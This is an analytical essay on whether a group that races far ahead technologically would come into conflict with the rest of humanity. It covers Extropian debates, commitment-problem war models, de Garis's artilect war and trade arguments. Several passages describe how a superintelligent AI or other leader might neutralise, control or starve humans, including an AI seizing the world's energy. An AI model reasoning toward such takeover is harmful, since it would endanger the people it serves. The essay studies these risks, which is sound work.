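# Whether Conflict Is Likely When One Group Pulls Far Ahead of the Rest of Humanity

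## The question and the three options

Some technologies make their own next versions easier to build. Engineers use computers to design faster computers, and the profits from one invention pay for research on another. If this process is fast enough, a group that starts slightly ahead may end up far more capable than everyone else. Writers on the long-term future have asked since at least the 1990s whether such a lead would cause conflict. The people left behind might attack while they still could, the leader might attack first, or the two sides might coexist despite a gap that neither likes.

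Anders Sandberg (1998), in *Re: Singularity or Holocaust?*, imagined two neighbours at the start of such a lead. One has good equipment for amplifying intelligence, uses it to earn money, and spends the money on better equipment. The other, who is not quite as bright, also improves but falls further and further behind. Suppose the first starts at 100 on some scale of capability and the second at 50. If both double in ten years, they reach 200 and 100. The absolute gap (the difference) grows from 50 to 100, while the relative gap (the ratio) stays at two to one. If the first instead doubles twice in that time and the second once, they reach 400 and 100, and both gaps widen.

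On a world scale, the first neighbour becomes the leading edge, or the leader, which is the group, state, company or alliance with the most advanced technology. Those behind are everyone else, from close rivals to the least advanced. Sandberg called the two sides the "haves" and the "have-nots".

### The 1998 thread

Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience researcher, was writing to the Extropians mailing list. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and most were libertarians. Jim McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a profile for the British newspaper *The Observer*, reported that they wanted to become immortal, travel through space, and privatise the oceans and the air. *A double feature on the extropians*, a later forum post about the list's archive, names the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the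 AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky among the prominent members. The post's author was surprised at how much of the present debate about AI and human extinction the list had covered by 1996.

The members often discussed the "singularity", a predicted period of technological change so fast that it would break with everything before it. On 25 February 1998, Paul Hughes (1998), in *Singularity or Holocaust?*, quoted a warning that another member, den Otter, had posted four days earlier. Den Otter had written that unless transhumanists organised themselves, "the powers that be will crush us like worms", and only some of the rich and powerful would survive. Hughes could find no fault in this argument and drew a bleaker conclusion from it. If the ruthless win, he wrote, future life on Earth will descend from people far worse than Mao, Stalin and Hitler, and if natural selection commonly produces that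 result, any life elsewhere in the universe may have the same character. He asked whether anyone saw it differently.

Den Otter explained his reasons in other threads that year. In August, den Otter (1998) argued in *Re: 5,000,000,000 transhumans?* that nobody would sell or give away godlike power the way companies sell telephones and cars. Businessmen need other people to make and buy their products, and dictators need their people to stay in power, but he saw "no rational reason to distribute this kind of power once you have it". In November, den Otter (1998) added in *Re: Transhumanity and "inhumanity"* that future technology could give one person the strength of a whole nation. He argued that a single vastly expanded mind would be its own army, workforce and scientific establishment, so a Hitler who got there first could kill or enslave everyone else without suffering for it.

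### Sandberg's argument

Sandberg began his long answer, posted on 26 February, by asking what Hughes meant by the singularity. It could mean that growth curves become vertical in a finite time, or that they steepen and then level off at a very high ceiling. It could also just mean the point past which no prediction is possible, in which case Sandberg thought there was little to discuss. He kept the first two meanings because both involve accelerating change that people would have to live through.

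Sandberg started from the rule of thumb that "exponential change makes differences grow exponentially". The neighbours illustrate it, and he thought national economies did too. In 1998 many poor countries were doing reasonably well but looked almost static beside the rich ones, which could afford the scientists, engineers and businessmen who would make growth faster still. He granted that some forces narrow the gap. Researchers publish expensive results in journals and on the internet, where others can use them to leapfrog ahead, and rich groups give away some of their surplus, "voluntarily or not". This is called diffusion, the spread of technology to those who lack it, whether by trade, publication, copying or theft. Sandberg doubted that diffusion was strong enough, and used a small set of equations to support his view.

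People also tend to envy and fear anyone who grows too powerful, so tensions should rise long before anyone becomes superhuman. Even if most of the have-nots benefited from the progress of the haves, that would not help much, because some would still resent the haves.

Sandberg argued that the consequences of this resentment depend on whether those behind can seriously harm the leader. If they cannot, very little happens. The leader grows ever stronger, those behind grow more slowly, and both sides resent each other. The leader has no strong motive to destroy anyone, because it still gets the occasional useful idea from those behind. Even when contact no longer benefits the leader, breaking it off takes no effort, while removing the have-nots takes some. One part of humanity then leaves the rest, by now fairly advanced themselves, "in the dust". Sandberg qualified this by saying that the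 long-run fate of those behind would depend on resources, including whether they were worth anything as raw material. And if technology has a ceiling, everyone eventually reaches it, the differences shrink, and cooperation is more beneficial than fighting.

The danger arises when those behind can hurt the leader, for example through terrorism. Sandberg thought that powerful technologies make terror weapons easier to build, and that "the shields are not keeping pace with the spears". He said a lunatic somewhere might be building a weapon of mass destruction from fairly old technology, such as fertiliser. Spending on goodwill lowers the chance that somebody will use such a weapon but never eliminates it, so the situation grows less stable as technology advances. He allowed one exception, a standoff like the Cold War, which would require a few groups to keep strict control of the relevant technologies.

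That leaves the leader with three courses:

1. Speeding ahead. The leader grows until it reaches a safe region, a level of technology at which nothing those behind can do would seriously hurt it. (Sandberg doubted that anyone could work out beforehand where that level lies.)
2. Controlling. The leader leaves those behind in existence but limits what they can build or do.
3. Neutralising. The leader removes the ability of those behind to do harm, by killing, disarming, sabotaging or altering them.

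These definitions are tighter than his. The body of his message describes the middle option as making terrorism less likely, and only the closing summary describes it as an attempt "to control the situation". His examples of neutralising include extinction, which he called the traditional method, and subtle brainwashing. They also include steering people away from dangerous technologies and ideas, and "gnatbot police", presumably robots the size of insects, but these two count as control under the definitions above because they leave people alive and only restrict them.

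He saw neutralising as the "obvious solution" from the leader's side, but listed several problems with it. The leader loses the help of people who remain useful up to very large differences in ability. The victims may find out and attack. The groups just below the leader may see it exterminate the weakest and conclude that they are next. Since both sides can foresee this, neither may want to start. Paranoia also has no natural stopping point once a group gives in to it.

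He then considered a more complicated case than two camps, in which players range continuously from the most advanced to the least. Everyone then has to deal with equals as well as with stronger and weaker parties, and the weaker ones can ally against whoever is on top. A leader can neutralise the rest only if it first pulls clearly ahead of them, and the others would watch keenly for any such move. The worst case is therefore a secretly planned jump ahead, because the player making it might become dominant before anyone could react. The leading group might also split. Its members would be growing fastest, so the strains among them would be the largest, and a split could slow the group enough for those behind to catch up slightly.

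He concluded that only speeding ahead to a safe region "appears to be completely stable", and that control and neutralisation both carry noticeable risks. He thought openness among the players was one of the best ways to handle the danger of sudden jumps, and a way for the have-nots to show that they have no evil plans. He ended by saying he was optimistic about a future that would be "much too interesting for us to like".

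Eugene Leitl had already told Hughes that futures of this kind are unpredictable, especially when superintelligences are involved. Philip Witham (1998), replying under the same subject line, thought that Sandberg had underrated the market. Most of the world's computing power was in cheap personal computers, because mass sales pay for design work. By the logic of the neighbours, whoever owned the most computing power should instead have earned the most, bought more, and ended up with nearly all of it. Witham expected products that improve the human mind to follow the same pattern as personal computers. In a second message, Hughes answered that nanotechnology, manufacturing by the precise placement of atoms, could make the haves self-sufficient. They would then have no economic reason to keep potential rivals around, though they might still want them for new stories and plays. Hanson pointed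 out that economists had modelled growth extensively, and Sandberg agreed, describing himself as "just an amateur in this area".

### The same worry in September

The subject came up again seven months later, in a more organised discussion. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had popularised the idea of the singularity. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. An open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

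The collection opens with a comment by Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, which Michael Nielsen (1998) reproduced in full in *Singularity: remarks on Benford's comments*. Benford expected most of humanity to take no part in a singularity. He thought a small segment that took off would still have to protect its physical well-being "against the slings and arrows of outraged humanity", because "envy is eternal". He also thought that breakdowns and failures of power or support would interrupt the separation, and that anyone who wanted to command physical power would still have to deal with the rest of the species. Vinge disagreed only with that last point. He thought the beings who went ahead would soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially depend on the "stay-behinds". This disagreement matters for Sandberg's first branch, because a leader that needs nothing from the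 people behind it is also harder for them to hurt.

Hal Finney (1998), a programmer on the list, described a similar scenario in which no one was malicious. New ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push forward as fast as they could, others would hang back, and others would try to hold society together. He called this "social shear", after the strain in a material whose layers slide past one another, and noted that such strain often ends in catastrophe. Hanson replied that economic growth had worked this way for a long time. He said people had always had more ideas than they could put into practice, and the rate at which society absorbs change had long limited growth.

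### Who leads, and who attacks

Most of the 1998 writers imagined the leader as an enhanced or posthuman group, people who had raised their own intelligence or copied their minds into computers before others could. Den Otter considered the extreme case of a single person. The advantage of such a leader is in its own minds, and it may be able to leave Earth. Sandberg, in another message to the thread, suggested that Earth might have too little energy and too much gravity and oxygen for such "godlings", who would consume asteroids instead.

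The leader may also be a state. Vinge, replying to Sandberg's contribution to the September discussion, imagined two nation states with military programmes to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that whoever finished first would win permanently. They spy on each other with increasingly advanced technology, and as the race comes down to its final hours, both take very large risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event". A state cannot move to the asteroids. Its cities and laboratories are within range of weapons its rivals already own, and it can retaliate with its own.

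The third version, and the one closest to present circumstances, is a company with very capable AI. Den Otter named big companies and government research as the two most likely sources of AI and of the technology for copying minds. A company usually has no army, and it works on the territory of a state that could seize what it has built. It is also unclear who inside the company would hold the power. Randall Randall (1998), in his reply to Hughes, thought the scientists who made the decisive breakthrough would choose. A machine that could copy itself in an hour would suddenly make money and most military power pointless, so he saw no reason for them to hand it to their bosses or the government. Den Otter replied in November that they would hand it over, because the people who pay for research have security men to watch the scientists. He noted that the builders of the first atomic bomb had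 worked with it only under strict government supervision. Randall also thought the danger depended on a single advance mattering more than all others, which he considered likely. If there were instead a series of equally important advances, he thought many people would stay close behind the richest and most powerful.

Whoever leads, either side can start the violence. Den Otter and Hughes feared that the leader would attack everyone else, while Benford had in mind an attack on the leader by the people it had left. Sandberg connected the two, arguing that the leader considers neutralising the have-nots because some of them might strike, and that they may strike because they have discovered what the leader is doing. Those behind have both a reason to attack and a chance of succeeding only during the vulnerable period, which runs from when they see the leader pulling away until it reaches the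 safe region. The leader can still attack them long after that.

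## The case that conflict is likely

Envy or panic could start a war between a leading group and those behind it, but war could also start without them. Political scientists have shown that two calm, well-informed sides can end up fighting when both expect one of them to become much stronger. Other writers worry that fear and contempt might grow between enhanced and ordinary people, or that people might quarrel over whether anybody should go ahead at all.

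### The commitment problem

War destroys things, so it leaves the two sides less to divide than they would have had without fighting. Some peaceful division should therefore leave both better off than war would. In his 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on such a division, and gave two main answers.

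His first answer was private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reasons to lie about them. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they would not have believed a bare claim of strength, and revealing the war plan would have ruined it. A group that has secretly pulled ahead is in a similar position, because those behind may refuse terms they would accept if they knew how strong it was.

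The second answer matters more here because it applies even when nobody has secrets. In a commitment problem, a peaceful deal fails because a party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep it. If no court or world government can enforce the deal, those behind may prefer a preventive war, attacking now because they expect to be in a worse position later.

Suppose, for example, that the leader and those behind are dividing something worth 1 in each of five periods, such as the income from a territory. Whoever wins a war takes all of it from then on, and each side bears a one-time cost of 0.2 for fighting. Those behind would win with probability 0.5 in the first period, but the leader's progress will cut that to 0.1 from the second period onwards.

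If those behind attack now, they can expect half of 5, minus the 0.2 they lose by fighting, which comes to 2.3. The leader also expects 2.3 from a war and would rather give them enough to prevent one. In the first period it can give them everything, which is worth 1. By the second period those behind are weaker, and a war would give them only a tenth of the remaining 4, minus 0.2, which is 0.2. The leader therefore has no reason to give them more than 0.2 over all the later periods together. Peace is worth at most 1.2 to them, so they attack.

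Both sides lose by this. If the leader paid those behind 1 now and 1.3 later, those behind would get as much as they expect from war, and the leader would keep 2.7, which is more than it would get by fighting. The leader would agree to this deal in the first period, but in the second it would cut the remaining payment from 1.3 to 0.2, and those behind can predict this.

Other starting points give different results:

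| Chance that those behind would win | Value to them of war now | Most that peace can give them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 now, 0.1 from period 2 | 2.3 | 1.2 | War |
| 0.5 now, 0.4 from period 2 | 2.3 | 2.4 | Peace |
| 0.5 now, then 0.1 lower in each period | 2.3 | 2.4 | Peace |
| 0.1 throughout | 0.3 | 1.2 | Peace |

The speed of the shift matters more than the size of the gap. If the chance of winning for those behind falls only to 0.4, they could still expect 1.4 from a war in the second period. The leader has to give them that much later on, so peace can give them 2.4 in total. If their chance is 0.1 from the start, war is worth only 0.3 to them and a small offer is enough to keep the peace, even though the leader is as far ahead as it ever gets in the case that ends in war. Their chance can also fall from 0.5 to 0.1 without a war, provided it drops by only 0.1 per period. They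 then stay strong enough for a while that the leader has to keep making offers, and it gives them 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and finally nothing.

Powell (2006) turned this into a general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem*. He measured each side's power by what it could secure by fighting. Bargaining breaks down when one side's power grows, within a single period, by more than the two sides would save by staying at peace. In the first case in the table, the leader's expected gain from war rises by 1.1, from 2.3 to 3.4, while peace saves only the 0.4 that the two sides would spend on fighting.

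Powell also worked out a version with no final period, in which war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize and one side expects a single, permanent drop of Δ in its chance of winning. If the players value the future almost as much as the present, war follows when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, an expected drop of 12 percentage points is enough to cause it. If war would destroy a third, the drop has to exceed 50 points, and if it would destroy half or more, no drop is large enough. Very destructive weapons therefore weaken the motive for preventive war, at least among people who take the destruction into account.

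Fearon stressed that the declining side in his model "fears the peace it will have to accept" and does not expect the other side to attack it later. A sincere promise from the leading group never to invade anyone would not remove this fear, because the group could still use its strength to set the terms on trade, borders and everything else the two sides divide.

Fearon's main historical example is 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's growing military power would let it push harder in the Balkans and so endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thought such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing", since a stronger Russia could have pushed further anyway and Austria would have had to accept it. He did not claim that this alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept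 Austria's demands on Serbia, and their fear of Russia's future strength mainly made them more willing to risk a wider war.

By the same reasoning, a rising state might reduce the risk of war by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, so that others have less reason to attack it. Fearon interpreted the old European custom of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. But sources of power are awkward to use as concessions, because each transfer changes what the other side can demand next. In later work that Powell discusses, Fearon showed that two states can still avoid war if power moves between them in small enough steps. The difficulty arises with something like a mountain pass, which gives its new owner a sudden military advantage. A decisive technology that the leader can only share completely or not at all would raise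 the same difficulty.

A large advantage from striking first also makes peace harder. Fearon compared it to two gunslingers without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back and prefers mutual peace to a gunfight, but neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Powell treated this as another sudden shift in power, since a side that doesn't attack gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Fearon doubted that this would often cause a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had all lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thought first-strike advantages made war more likely by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

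So far those behind have had the stronger reason to attack, but Powell also described a motive for the leader. Deterring an enemy costs money every year, and a war that eliminated the enemy might be cheaper than deterring it forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote in a letter that the cost of keeping ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". By this reasoning, a leader that stays vulnerable for decades is more dangerous to those behind than one that soon becomes safe.

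The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence. The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict* replies in effect that a fast enough take-off would leave the weaker side with no useful way to strike. In terms of the example, those behind would learn of the danger only when their chance had already dropped to 0.1. The most dangerous shift is one that is fast but still visible in advance.

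### Fear and contempt between kinds of people

Fearon and Powell assume that each side would accept a good enough bargain that it could rely on. That is harder to assume if one side regards the other as a lesser form of life. In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the legal scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi expected human genetic engineering to lead to this view. They drafted an international treaty that would require states to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm deliberately given heritable genetic changes. They warned in its preamble that a new human species or subspecies "could easily lead to genocide or slavery".

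They reasoned that cloning would lead to attempts to produce better children, and that success would eventually create a new species, the posthumans. The posthumans would probably see ordinary humans as "inferior, even savages, and fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans might foresee this and kill the posthumans first. The scholars called this potential for genocide predictable and concluded that such experiments were potential weapons of mass destruction.

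Their evidence for this sequence is thin. They take the division of humanity into two kinds from a forecast by the biologist Lee Silver, who imagined a genetically enriched class, the "GenRich", living beside the "naturals", and they also cite the novels of Nancy Kress. Neither the forecast nor the novels can show that such a division would end in slaughter. Their point about human rights is better. People claim these rights as members of one human family, so anyone outside that family, on either side of the division, may lose the protection the rights provide.

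*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) answered both points. Western societies once denied full moral status to women, men without property and people who were not white. They later extended it to all of these groups without taking it away from anyone else, and Bostrom saw no reason why they could not extend it again. He agreed that some group may always decide that another is fit for slavery or slaughter, but said that this is why societies have laws, courts and police, which already protect people of very unequal strength and intelligence from one another. He also doubted that there would be two separate camps, because enhancements would more likely produce a continuum of abilities that overlapped with those of unenhanced people. He noted that the tallest 90 percent of the population could already join forces to kill or enslave the shortest 10 percent, but do not.

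The comparison with height shows that the power to gang up on a minority is not enough to make people do it, but not that enhancement would be as harmless a difference as height. People have rarely organised politics around height but have often organised it around ancestry and religion, and enhanced families who married among themselves might come to resemble a caste. Bostrom's appeal to law also assumes that the state remains stronger than any group inside it.

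Bostrom recognised that courts and police might not always be enough. He considered someone who wanted to create, or become, a being so capable that one or a few of them could take over the planet. He thought this prospect was not imminent, but that superintelligent machines might raise it in a few decades. He said the creator would then have a duty to make sure that the new being had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. A leader whom no one else could restrain fits this case. Bostrom's best argument for the safety of those behind would no longer apply, and their safety would depend on what kind of mind the leader had.

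McIntosh (2010) wrote in *The Transhuman Security Dilemma* that Bostrom's picture might hold within a liberal community, but "the world is not yet such a community". States have no common police force, and enhancement could create a security dilemma between them. One state arms to protect itself, others see the weapons as a threat and arm too, and all end up less safe. The dilemma is worse when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and when a small change in strength could leave a state exposed.

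Enhancement fits this description well. A drug that keeps a surgeon alert through a long operation will also keep a soldier alert. McIntosh described a programme at DARPA, the American military research agency, that aimed to extend soldiers' mental performance by at least 96 hours without sleep, and perhaps by more than 168. He speculated that armies might later want to weaken their soldiers' inhibition against killing. If the change were heritable, the soldiers' children would have a weaker inhibition too. He also argued that a society that made its members gentler would be at a disadvantage against any society that did not.

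He expected regulation to fail because armies, companies and parents would each gain from adopting the technology, and outsiders would find it hard to check what anyone had done. He also thought suspicion could become permanent. If some minds could plan much further ahead than others, the others would never know whether an economic collapse or a natural disaster was an accident or an attack.

McIntosh made a good case for expecting arms races and constant mistrust, but a weaker one for expecting war. By his own account, the first users of a technology pay the most for it, and later users can erode their advantage. Rivals who keep copying one another stay fairly close together, so none pulls far ahead. Unlike the commitment problem, the security dilemma arises largely because states cannot be sure what others intend, so evidence of peaceful intentions could ease it. In Fearon's model, the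 two sides already understand each other's motives perfectly, and the side that is behind still attacks.

### Competition for the same resources

On the Extropians list, Raymond Van De Walker tried to derive the same hostility from biology. In May 1999 he asked how anyone could prevent a war of extermination between humans and transhumans, or between different transhuman species. Sandberg answered that rational species would trade and cooperate rather than start a costly and dangerous war, provided that there were few irrational agents and no "dominant technologies", meaning technologies that give whoever has them total dominance over anyone who does not.

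Van De Walker replied that wars of extermination between intelligent species were inevitable "by simple Malthusian principles". When two species use the same niche, they either divide it or one dies out. Humans do not divide niches, he said, because they adapt every part of the environment to their own use, and other intelligent species would do the same. Sandberg then asked him to imagine that a species identical to humans except for its green skin appeared tomorrow. It would share the human niche completely, but Sandberg saw no reason for a war apart from the usual prejudice against people who look different.

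In June, Van De Walker conceded that green skin was probably not enough of a difference and turned to a model that the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins had published in 1967. It compares the carrying capacities of two species that compete for the same resources, meaning the populations that the environment can support. If the capacities are nearly equal, the species can coexist even when they live in very similar ways. If one has a much lower capacity, it survives only by living quite differently from the other. Ecologists had tested the idea on freshwater fish and Caribbean lizards. Van De Walker argued that transhumans would be fitter by definition, so ordinary humans would die out unless something else intervened, which gave them "strong incentives to exterminate transhumans early-on".

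In the model, one population crowds out another by using up the resources the other needs, which can happen without fighting. War is part of the argument only because humans, unlike lizards, could foresee this result. Van De Walker had arrived at a preventive war through a different argument, in which those behind attack because their position is about to get worse.

Sandberg thought the ecology had been applied wrongly. Competing species often survive by specialising, and he expected humans and transhumans to take up different kinds of work for the same reason. Rich countries could support far more children than poor ones but have fewer, so people do not always multiply until they fill the space available. Transhumans could also use resources that humans cannot reach, such as those in space. He also expected there to be people at every level between ordinary and superhuman. Anyone who tried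 to push the weakest aside would face opposition from many others, including powerful beings whom the weak had paid to protect them.

The point about children is good evidence against a fixed drive to multiply, but it may not apply to minds that can copy themselves, which might not share the human reasons for having small families. The last point assumes that there is no large gap in power. In 1999 Sandberg called such a gap "highly unlikely", because new technologies usually start out weak and improve people gradually. The year before, he had argued that accelerating change makes differences grow and had doubted that diffusion could limit them. His later confidence that there would be no war of extermination therefore does not apply to the runaway leader described in his 1998 message.

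Van De Walker's solution was to stop humanity from splitting into species. People could differ greatly in intelligence and other abilities as long as they could still have children together. Sandberg agreed that such a population would probably do better economically than separate species, but he had already pointed out that being one species had never stopped humans from fighting wars.

### A war over whether to go ahead

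Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, expected the fighting to start before anyone had pulled far ahead. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he wrote that twenty-first-century politics would probably center on the question "Who or what is to be the dominant species on this planet?", and he called for a world conference to debate it. He named the new species "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and predicted in a later conference paper, *The Artilect War*, that their mental capacities would be trillions of trillions of times above the human level.

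De Garis expected humanity to split over whether to build artilects. The Cosmists would support building them, the Terrans would oppose it, and a third group, the Cyborgs, would want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, he argued that if the Cosmists insisted on building artilects, the Terrans would eventually try to exterminate the Cosmists to save the human species. The Cosmists would expect this and prepare to defend themselves. De Garis said he belonged to both camps.

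De Garis estimated the war's death toll by extrapolating from the twentieth century, when about 200 million people died for political reasons in wars, purges and genocides. He extended that curve to the late twenty-first century and its weapons and arrived at billions of dead, which he called "gigadeath". Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* reports that he expected the war in the second half of the century, with weapons probably based on nanotechnology.

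This number deserves little weight. It rests on the assumption that deaths rise with the power of weapons, but they also depend on how often people go to war and which weapons they choose. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although arsenals became far more powerful. The figure of 200 million also includes purges, in which governments killed their own citizens for reasons that have little in common with a worldwide dispute about machines.

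De Garis also assumed too quickly that a disagreement would produce two armies. A major war requires each camp to control territory, money and weapons. If Cosmists and Terrans lived side by side in every country, elections, laws and the police would handle their dispute unless governments took opposite sides. Many people would hold views between the two, and the Cyborgs already don't fit neatly into either camp. The Terrans want no one to build artilects, and they could try to achieve that without exterminating anyone, by closing laboratories and chip factories. Killing the people who know how to build the machines would make sense to them only if all milder measures had failed.

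The Cosmists might also leave Earth, but this would satisfy the Terrans only if they believed that the artilects would never come back. The Cosmists could not promise this on behalf of beings far more intelligent than themselves. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised an interview in which de Garis foresaw the Cosmists escaping from an Earth dominated by Terrans. Finney compared this with the roboticist Hans Moravec's suggestion that AIs in space might leave Earth alone for some time.

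The commitment problem is real even though the numbers are doubtful. It looks especially hard to solve because humanity either builds artilects or does not, which leaves the two camps no room for compromise. Powell argued that even an issue like this need not lead to war. The two sides could draw lots, with the same odds that each would have in battle, and avoid the losses of fighting. The draw would fail because the loser would not accept the result. Cosmists who lost could go on building in secret, and Terrans who lost could still attack before the machines were finished.

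## The case that a wide gap can stay peaceful

Several writers have explained why a leader and those behind might choose not to fight. The leader may earn more by trading with those behind than by attacking them, or care too little about them to bother. If many groups are at intermediate levels, none may be strong enough to dominate the rest. Strong and weak groups might also live under the same law. All four arguments have some force, but they weaken as the lead grows.

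### Gains from trade

A leader that does everything better than those behind can still gain by trading with them, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Both sides gain if each specialises in the work that requires it to give up the least other output. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates this with two imaginary countries, although its purpose is to criticise people who rely on the idea too much. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch.

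Freedonia is better at both, but its advantage is larger in buns. In the time it needs for one hot dog, it could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. If they exchange two buns for each hot dog, both do better than they would alone. Suppose each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs:

| | Hours of work without trade | Hours of work with trade | Hours saved |
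|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| Sylvania | 50 | 45 | 5 |

In 1998 Witham thought that trade would also narrow the gap. He imagined a "Power", the Extropians' word for a superhuman being, who had just pulled ahead. She would find human goods and services very cheap, while humans could rarely afford hers. She would therefore buy more from humans than she sold to them, which would raise the value of their "personal currency" until they partly caught up. He also expected billions of people with growing incomes to remain richer in total than any individual. Because they would be such a large market, the leader would grow faster by helping the rest of the world advance, which he called "a selfish act".

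All of this requires the Power to keep buying from others, and the self-sufficient leader Hughes described would not need to. He thought such a leader might still lose the benefit of other people's creativity, as the English nobility would have missed the Renaissance if it had killed the rest of Europe in the sixteenth century. But he doubted this too, because an AI might produce endless novelty tailored to its user's tastes.

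However, self-sufficiency alone does not end trade. Freedonia could have made all its own hot dogs, but it still gained by buying some. Trade stops being worthwhile for the leader when keeping the other side alive uses up something it needs more.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a leader that is an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It is better than humans at everything, including repairing its own servers. If it is short of computer chips, any computing it uses to steer a repair robot is lost to the search for primes, so it gains by hiring humans for the repairs and paying them with something it can easily spare, such as the formula for a vaccine. If it is short of energy, humans are using energy it needs, and it can do the repairs with less energy than they would. It then has a strong reason to seize the world's power supply and let them starve.

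Salib and Goldstein suggested that a more powerful AI might solve its energy shortage, for instance by inventing fusion reactors. That would help for a while, but an AI whose goal is to find as many primes as possible would keep making chips until energy ran short again, because it is much easier to make more chips than more sunlight or land.

Comparative advantage also shows only that trade is better than no trade, and conquest may be better still. Suppose that the Freedonians need 25 hours of work per round to meet their needs with trade, but would need only 23 if they held Sylvania's fields. If conquering the fields would take 20 hours once, the two hours saved each round would make up for that in ten rounds. Yudkowsky made the same point about European settlers and Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land they lived on.

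The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney modelled the choice between fighting and bargaining over Native American land in a 1994 article. As The American Conservative summarised it, disputes were more likely to turn violent if better weapons made fighting easier for one side, and more likely to end in a bargain if a tribe's rights to the land were clear. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, an account of the article, reports that treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, when warfare began to replace negotiation. Reason magazine's *The War-Treaty Ratio* connects the change with the standing army that the United States established in the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. The timing fits the model, though one case cannot separate the army's effect from that of other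 changes on the frontier. Both sides had gained from bargaining in the earlier period, but this did not protect the tribes once conquest became easier.

Salib and Goldstein tried to show that trade can be more profitable than conquest if the trading continues long enough. In their model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gains 5,000 and leaves the opponent with nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A single exchange of goods earns each side 3, but they can repeat it, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than it would have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that humans and AIs can trade with confidence.

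This calculation leaves out discounting, the lower value people give to later gains. Salib and Goldstein wrote that including it would generally just raise the number of exchanges needed, but a high enough discount makes attacking the better choice. If each exchange is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 gained by attacking. At 0.01 percent, the series is worth 30,000, and trade is much better than attacking. Peace in the model therefore depends on the parties being patient and trading often. The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000 as trade makes both sides richer, although an attacker could seize the new wealth too.

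Salib and Goldstein cite encouraging but limited evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But none of these people lived beside a group that could take everything they owned while losing almost nothing itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that neither the losses from fighting nor the profits of trade would restrain an arbitrarily powerful AI.

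People who fall behind may also be unable to live on what they earn. Trade cuts the time Sylvania's people must work to feed themselves from 50 hours to 45, but if they can manage only 40, they still go hungry. Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Epoch AI, 2025) applies this point to human wages. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work. Adding it to the economy is like adding an enormous number of workers.

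Barnett used a standard formula in which output equals *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*, where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour and *K* is capital, such as factories and roads. If land is also scarce, *a* and *b* add up to less than 1. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, for example, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital halves the wage unless technology improves. Barnett thought technology might improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years, but not forever, because technology has physical limits. He guessed there was a one in three chance that within 20 years wages would fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two in three chance that they would within 100.

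*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which output eventually grows in proportion to computing power and labour, so a shortage of land does not hold it back. Wages approach the value of the computing that could do the same work. Whether people can live on that depends on how much the computing would earn in other uses. Barnett's gloomier forecast relies on land or energy eventually becoming scarce, which seems likely if AI keeps multiplying but could take a very long time. He also stressed that people whose wages are too low to live on might still have dividends, welfare payments or charity. The first two depend on the leader continuing to respect the law.

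### Indifference

A leader that gains nothing from those behind might ignore them. In Sandberg's equations, the benefit of contact depends on everyone's combined capability, and its burden rises with the leader's own. If ideas are easy to share, contact can remain worthwhile across a very large gap. Once it stops being worthwhile, an indifferent leader would leave, since Sandberg reckons that removing those behind would take some resources while leaving would take none.

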